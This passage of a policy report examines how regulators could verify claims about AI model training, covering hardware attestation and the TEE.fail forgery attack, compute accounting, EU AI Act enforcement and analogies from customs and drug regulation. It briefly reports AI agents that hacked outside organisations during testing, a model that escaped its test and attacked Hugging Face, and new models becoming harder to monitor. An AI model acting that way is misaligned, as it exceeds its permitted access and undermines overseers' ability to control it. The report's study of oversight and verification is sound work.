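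The regulator doesn't have to see the novels, but someone it trusts has to check them. A publishers' association could examine the collection, confirm the licences and publish the collection's hash. Someone also has to read the training code, in case it fetches extra text during the run. The starting model needs its own certificate, as in proof-of-learning.

### Runs that need thousands of chips

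A leading model trains on far more hardware than this. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), large models are too big to train on one machine, let alone in its protected part. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full-scale training inside a trusted environment is often impractical because the most widely available environments run on ordinary processors, which are too slow. Newer chips may change this. In 2025 Harack and colleagues noted that Nvidia was advertising protected computing across large clusters of its Blackwell chips at close to normal speed.

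For now, *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes replaying a sample of the training, as Liu and Sharma do, but inside a trusted environment. The developer trains on ordinary chips at full speed and can keep its weights secret, because they never leave the trusted environment during the check. The check can still miss a single novel hidden in the training data, because it replays only a sample of the training.

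### Signed files and public logs

A developer can also sign the finished model, whatever hardware it used. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a system that programmers use to sign software. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and gets a certificate that typically lasts ten minutes. The developer then signs the model's hash and sends the signature to a public log, where nobody can change past entries. Signing Llama 3.1 405B, whose files came to about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent on hashing. Signing an eight-billion-weight model took 1.5 seconds.

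The signature shows that someone who controlled the developer's account released this exact file. The log lets a regulator confirm that it has the same version as everyone else, so a developer can't secretly give the regulator a cleaner model than the one customers download. Few developers sign their models so far. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used an older signing method the site offers.

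None of this shows how the developer trained the model, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can also sign a model trained on pirated novels. The researchers therefore also propose that developers commit to a list of their training data, in a form that lets them prove later whether a given item is on it without revealing the rest. This proof covers only the list, so the regulator would still need a hardware certificate or a replay to connect the list to the weights. The proof also depends on an exact match, so a developer that had stripped the page numbers from a novel before training could truthfully prove that the author's own file was not on the list.

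### When the developer owns the machine

Companies mostly use trusted execution environments to protect their data on rented computers. They can reasonably assume that a big cloud company won't take its servers apart to spy on them. But a regulator can't assume that a developer with something to hide won't tamper with a machine it owns.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. It requires physical access to the machine and, according to CyberInsider, less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted the secret keys that recent Intel and AMD processors use to sign reports, in some cases from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had been published weeks earlier and targeted servers with an older type of memory.

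Anyone who has such a key can sign whatever they like. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the researchers forged an Intel report full of nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying the attack also breaks Nvidia's attestation, because it depends on the processor's attestation.

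Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access. AMD planned no firmware updates, and Intel can't fix the flaw by updating the processor's built-in code. The companies' position is defensible for cloud customers, but it leaves a regulator unprotected against physical attacks, the most obvious way to cheat. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, and their prototype depends on the same Intel and Nvidia technology. With such an attack, the developer in Texas could train on pirated novels and sign a certificate that lists the licensed ones.

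Baker and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that existing protections were probably hackable. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Chip makers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A regulator may also distrust the manufacturer, which could keep copies of the keys. A Chinese regulator might have this concern about Nvidia, or an American one about Huawei.

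Inspectors could instead guard the hardware by checking it at installation, sealing it, leaving cameras running and returning at random times. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each chip a challenge every few seconds that it can answer only with its private key, so that removing the chip to tamper with it would leave a gap in its responses. AI chips break down often, though, so a gap alone would be weak evidence of tampering. The developer could also rent its machines from an independent cloud company, which would have less reason to help it cheat unless the company's government told it to.

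### Accounting for a whole data centre

A genuine certificate for one training run doesn't rule out other runs. In separate 2025 reports, Baker and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, and Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford, consider how states could check all large-scale AI computing under a treaty. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks: that declared jobs took place as described, that they followed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no large clusters of chips are hidden elsewhere. A cheat needs to defeat only one check, so the system is about as strong as the weakest.

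| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Inspectors trace random samples of chips from factory to destruction | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Workload logs | Chips sign a certificate for every job and keep a count, so that a missing one shows | The chips themselves must be secure |
| Sampling and re-running | Trusted machines repeat random parts of declared jobs | A developer may invent records that pass |
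| Network monitoring | Devices record samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | Nobody knows how to confirm from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
| Power meters | Analysts compare electricity use with the declared jobs | The estimates are imprecise |

Network monitoring also produces a huge amount of data. A device that recorded all traffic on a server connection running at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Devices between individual chips would have to handle about ten times as much, and installing them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

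Small gaps in the record of chip use can hide a whole training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the missing 1.08 million equal what Olmo 3's main pre-training run used. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to catch activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. They say their methods could check a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. A ban on any opted-out work applies to all the data, so their methods might not be able to check it.

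These checks would expose trade secrets if inspectors read the logs directly. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. The developer's own data centre would publish only hashes of its data, code and results. Later, the developer would send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where software would check them against the hashes, run the verifier's tests and release only the verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted something similar on a small scale with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests inside protected hardware.

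### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough machines.

Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until research makes substantial progress, but they don't say when that will be. In early 2025, they found that most of the open problems were getting little or no attention. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one leading design, a tamper-proof guard device attached to AI chips, and expected to give $2–10 million more for hardware methods in 2025.

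Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start soonest because they need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Any of these people might report a violation. However, a developer could give the forbidden work to a few loyal employees, and AI may soon do more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report it.

Neither timetable is based on a trial of a complete system. The reports are also not fully independent of each other, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

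### Would a state let inspectors in?

The two reports disagree most about existing chips. Harack and colleagues see a chance of rapid progress because leading chips already have protected modes, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these modes are secure enough. TEE.fail supports that doubt for machines that nobody is watching. However, Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, which would make a physical attack much harder to hide. Whether their plan is feasible therefore depends on whether governments would admit foreign inspectors.

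Harack and colleagues cite 2023 work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe as an example of research that found AI verification politically infeasible, but object that it did not consider technology that can check data without revealing it. They also point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. A visitor to a data centre would see only racks, cables and the building's layout, which are much less sensitive than a missile site.

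The monitoring equipment is a bigger worry for the host. Detailed readings of a chip's power use can sometimes reveal what it is processing, even in protected mode. Harack and colleagues also say that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. A government that fears losing its best developer's weights has good reason to hesitate before adding foreign devices. The missile treaty was also reciprocal, and a country without a leading developer has no comparable site to open in return.

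Undeclared chips are a problem even when hosts cooperate. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Satellites can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing.

### What an importing country could require alone

An importing country can require some of this evidence as a condition of sale. Unless its own government forbids it, a developer can usually provide the evidence or invite an auditor onto its premises without a treaty.

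| Condition of sale | Could developers meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Sign the released weights and record the signature in a public log | Yes |
| Publish hashes of the data and checkpoints as training proceeds | Yes, for new models |
| Supply a hardware certificate for fine-tuning | Yes, for small runs |
| Train on machines that an independent company guards and auditors can inspect | Those that rent could try; those with their own data centres would have to let a guard in |
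| Supply a hardware certificate for all of pre-training | Not for leading models |

Requiring independent guards would do the most to make the certificates believable, because the TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the machine. A regulator could phase in this requirement by at first accepting certificates from a developer's own building, but treating them as no stronger evidence than the developer's signed statement.

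An importing country would need a chip registry to find a secret cluster, because no condition on the sale of models would reveal one. Chip makers and their suppliers hold most of the records. The EU is better placed than most importers, because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that states begin tracking AI chips and chip-making equipment on their own and combine their efforts later.

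## What can a regulator do when the model does not settle the question?

Normally, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it, so a developer wins if the evidence is inconclusive. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, faced this problem when it sued Google. A court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training Google's Gemini models on press articles breached EU law. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that the questions about training were inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He thought the questions about the answers from Google's chatbot were admissible, since the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users. The Court does not have to follow his advice.

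Legislators can change who has to prove what. They can require a provider to explain how it trained a model and punish the provider if the explanation is false, even if nobody can prove the original accusation. Some laws on imported goods go further and presume a violation when a seller cannot show how it made a product.

### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the Commission's main powers.

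| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | The request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a false answer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and demand access to it, including source code | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
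| 93 | Tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; demands to reduce a risk also require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the provider has had a chance to respond |

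The same maximum fine applies to a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that its crawler never visited a French newspaper's website, but the newspaper's server logs show that it did. The Commission can fine the developer for the false answer without showing that any article reached the training data. A test on the finished model can also justify a request, even if the test does not settle the question.

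But a fine deters lying only if the lie is likely to be discovered. A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of at most €300 million. If it puts the chance of exposure at 10%, the expected fine is at most €30 million, which may be much less than the cost of licensing the data or retraining the model. The threat of losing the European market increases the expected penalty.

The power to evaluate a model is less useful for questions about its history. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Even with this access, an inspector might find no trace of a dataset that the developer had deleted. None of the four articles mentions surprise visits to a provider's offices, which some other EU laws allow. Sorainen (2026),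 a law firm, describes a surprise visit the Commission made in Ireland in December 2025 while investigating the Chinese retailer Temu under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents.

The Commission unit that will use these powers has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028 is right, a team that size would have about three to nine models to watch per person. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency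 requirements* (2026).

With so few staff, the European Commission has good reason to start by talking to providers. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler, a partner at a firm that represents providers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

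Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

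The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. This was a sensible place for a small team to start, since anyone can see that a summary is missing, while checking whether a published one is true takes much more work. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

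Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the recipients of the requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them, so the Asian recipients could include Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, or could all be in other countries, such as South Korea or Japan.

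In September, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office sent the companies requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

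Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the authority to investigate these incidents, since they took place during testing and the Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Scannell's argument is serious for a model that the developer never released, but much weaker for one on sale in Europe, because the Act expressly requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model.

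*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers say about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

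### Providers with no one in Europe

Article 91 requires the provider or its representative to answer the Commission's requests for information. But foreign providers that offer only open-source models without systemic risk do not need a representative. This exemption might cover DeepSeek-V3, whose reported pre-training compute was well below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission would then have to send its request to the developer in China. If the developer ignored it, the Commission could impose a fine. Courts in one country rarely collect fines for a regulator in another, however, so the Commission would need to find money or property the developer held in Europe.

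Italy's data-protection authority faced this problem in January 2025, when it asked the companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and used for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

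A developer can also try to keep its model out of Europe through its licence. The Chinese company Tencent, for example, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licence for several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company still builds the model into a product for sale there, the European company becomes the model's provider. It must then give the Commission documents about a training process it never saw. The regulator has a company in Europe to question, but that company may be able to comply only by getting the records from the original developer or giving up the model.

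### Cotton from Xinjiang

Customs officers have the same difficulty with goods. They cannot tell from a shirt whether somebody was forced to pick the cotton, or from a steel beam how much carbon dioxide its maker emitted. Legislators wrote the rules for such goods without AI models in mind, so the rules are only an analogy for AI.

Since June 2022, an American law has required customs officers to presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list. To overcome the presumption, an importer must answer all the officers' questions and provide "clear and convincing evidence" that there was no forced labour. Customs granted no exceptions on this basis in the law's first two years. Importers instead got goods released by showing that the goods had no connection with Xinjiang or the listed companies.

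By mid-2025, officers had held more than 16,000 shipments under the law, worth about $3.7 billion, and refused entry to more than half. Its effect on forced labour is less clear, since manufacturers can send goods made with Xinjiang cotton to other countries and use other cotton in goods for the United States.

Laboratories can help by testing where the cotton grew. Plants take up hydrogen and oxygen from local water, and the ratio of heavier to lighter atoms (isotopes) of these elements varies from place to place. Customs ran 86 tests on clothes and shoes in 2022 and 2023, and 13 samples were consistent with cotton from Xinjiang. An isotope test can only indicate where the cotton grew, so customs relies on the legal presumption to connect that place to forced labour.

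A copyright law could combine a test and a presumption in the same way. If a model reproduced long passages of a novel, this would show that the developer had trained on the text. The law could then presume that the developer had no permission unless it produced a licence. In December 2025, French senators proposed a broader presumption. If evidence from an AI system's development or output made it plausible that the provider had used a work, a court would assume that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise.

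The effect of a law that presumes a developer used a work when there is plausible evidence of it depends heavily on what counts as plausible. When 5% of the documents tested were in the training data, only about 17% of the flags from the OLMo 2 membership test would have been correct, even with a nearly ideal reference model. A presumption based on those flags would mostly affect developers that had not used the work. A published canary code that ranks first out of 1,000 would be a much fairer basis for the presumption.

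The developer also needs a realistic way to rebut a presumption that it used a work. A shirt importer can trace its cotton to a farm in Texas. A developer accused of using one novel can search its training data and let an auditor repeat the search, if it kept the data and can show that nothing is missing. But no developer could prove that its data contained no opted-out works. The presumption would therefore be fairer if it covered only particular works, and only models whose training began after the law specified what records developers must keep.

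### Default values for steel

The EU's carbon border levy covers goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. Importers have to pay for the emissions from making these goods, but they can use default values instead of verified figures from the factory. The defaults are generally based on average emissions in the exporting country, plus a mark-up. For most goods the mark-up is 10% in 2026, rising to 30% in 2028.

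Suppose the default for a tonne of steel is two tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the mark-up raises to 2.2, and the levy is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Ignoring the discounts while the EU phases in the levy, an importer without verified figures pays €176. If the steel comes from a clean steelworks that emits 1.4 tonnes, verifying its emissions reduces the levy to €112. If it comes from a dirty one that emits 2.6 tonnes, verification would raise the levy to €208, so the steelworks does better without it. If the default is too low, the dirtiest producers will rely on it instead of reporting their true emissions.

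It is too early to know how well the defaults work, because importers will not start buying certificates for their 2026 goods until 2027. When importers first had to report emissions, in early 2024, only about a tenth of the affected companies in Germany and Sweden filed on time.

Default values would suit claims about training compute, which is also a quantity. The EU already uses one for companies that modify a model and cannot find out how much compute the original took. It could also presume a high number of training tokens for any open-weight model whose provider does not document the true figure. For a model with 32 billion weights, like Olmo 3, assuming 2,000 tokens per weight gives:

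C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (64 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the threshold for systemic risk. The Allen Institute could easily show that the real figure for its main run was less than a tenth of this, so the default would give it a strong reason to publish its records. But a provider that had trained on more tokens would already be over the threshold and would gain nothing by revealing the number.

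Copyright has no obvious equivalent, because nobody can sensibly assume that a model was trained on an average number of unlicensed novels. For private copying, many European countries charge a levy on blank discs or phones and share the money among rights holders, without finding out what each buyer copied. A similar levy on models could pay authors, but it would not enforce an author's decision to opt out.

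### Inspecting medicine factories

Drug regulators often cannot rely on testing the pills, because a contaminant may affect only some of them or escape the usual tests. American law therefore treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the drug. The same applies if the factory refuses an inspection.

The blood thinner heparin shows why inspecting production matters when tests of the product are not enough. In 2007 and 2008, suppliers in China mixed heparin with a cheaper substance that the standard tests could not distinguish from the real drug. American authorities received reports of dozens of deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never inspected the Chinese factory that supplied the ingredient, because its staff had confused the factory with one with a similar name.

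The FDA inspects factories abroad, but these inspections are slow and expensive. Government auditors found that the agency often gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, while most of its inspections in the United States were unannounced. The United States and the EU have reduced the work by accepting each other's inspections. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately and had recognised those of all member states by July 2019.

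Drug factory inspections would be hard to copy for AI training. A drug factory repeats the same process week after week, so an inspector can watch it. A developer may finish training a model months before a foreign regulator hears of it, leaving the inspector only the records. Inspectors could visit during the run if they knew about it in time. The AI Act helps with this because, according to the European Commission, providers must tell the Commission about models in the most capable class while still developing them.

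Mutual recognition also requires two authorities that check similar things. The American and British AI institutes have already assessed Kimi K3 together, so they could plausibly accept each other's safety tests. But no American agency checks whether developers in Texas respect French authors' opt-outs, so the EU has no foreign copyright inspection to recognise.

### Insiders and customers

An employee may know things that no test can reveal, for example that the training data included a folder of pirated novels. One genuine document from an insider can refute a claim that the developer used no opted-out works. A small team of regulators can also use it to work out exactly what to ask for. People who work with providers can report violations anonymously through the Commission's online tool.

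Employees outside Europe take a greater risk. EU law protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but a French regulator cannot make a company in Hangzhou rehire an engineer it has fired. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to American authorities, but it does not cover reports about copyright.

Companies that build products on a model can complain under Article 89 of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says they must explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. They cannot complain anonymously, although the Commission handles complaints confidentially. A start-up would know if a provider had failed to send it the required documents, but it may know no more than anyone else about the training data. It may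 also hesitate to accuse a company whose model it depends on. The French newspaper could use this channel only if it had built its own product on the model.

Private lawsuits can also bring out records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, pretrial disclosures showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Europeans may also be able to get records through American courts. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that American judges may order a company to hand over documents for a European Commission competition case, at the request of the company that complained. A start-up complaining under the AI Act might try the same, but judges can refuse such requests, as the lower court did in *Intel v. AMD*.

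### Weights that people have already downloaded

EU product law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which aims to get products back from customers. A provider can do both for a chatbot by switching it off in Europe. It can withdraw downloadable weights by deleting the file from its own page, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

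The Act places few duties on others who pass a model along. Importers have to check the paperwork for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some software for hiring or lending. Those rules do not apply until December 2027, and they do not cover general-purpose models by themselves. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model, not the website that hosts it, as the provider.

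The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and hosts may become liable if they know about such content and leave it up. If a court followed the Munich judges and found that a model contained copies of song lyrics, a host would have good reason to remove the weights. It is much less clear that a missing training summary makes the weights illegal content.

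Removing one file would not be enough, because users post modified versions and hashes would identify only exact copies. A host could find most ordinary derivatives of a banned model by comparing weights, as Zhu and colleagues did, though it would still have to examine very many files.

Nobody can realistically remove a copy from a private laptop, but the largest models do not fit on one. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so most Europeans who use the full model rely on a company to run it. A regulator can require those companies, and any business that sells products built on the model, to stop. This would end most commercial use, but researchers and determined individuals would keep their copies. Because an open-weight model is so hard to withdraw after release, a regulator should ask for evidence about it before the developer publishes it.

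### Objections

Foreign governments may see demands for evidence as disguised protectionism. Russia challenged the EU's carbon levy at the WTO in May 2025, and India and China have also criticised it. The usual reply is that the same rule binds domestic companies, and the Commission also sent its first requests to European developers. This answers the charge of open discrimination, but a rule can still favour local companies if they can satisfy it more easily, for instance because only European auditors may certify training records. The EU could reduce this problem by accepting equivalent evidence from abroad, as WTO judges expected the United States to do in the dispute over its shrimp import ban.

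Europeans could also lose access to useful models. A presumption that no developer can rebut would work as a ban, and start-ups that had built on a withdrawn model would suffer for its provider's conduct. Article 93 allows less drastic outcomes. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission would restrict, withdraw or recall models only "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to Cornelißen. This gradual approach protects customers, but it may also let a provider sell a model for months or years before it faces any penalty for its evasions.

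Developers have good reason to worry that secrets they give a regulator will be stolen. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems, and documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine later appeared online. The weights of a leading model would be an even more attractive target. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but hackers could still steal it. Instead of taking copies, the Commission could examine the weights and training data on computers that the developer controls and leave with only its findings. The developer might then interfere with the inspection, so the Commission would need hashes published during training to check that it was seeing the original files.
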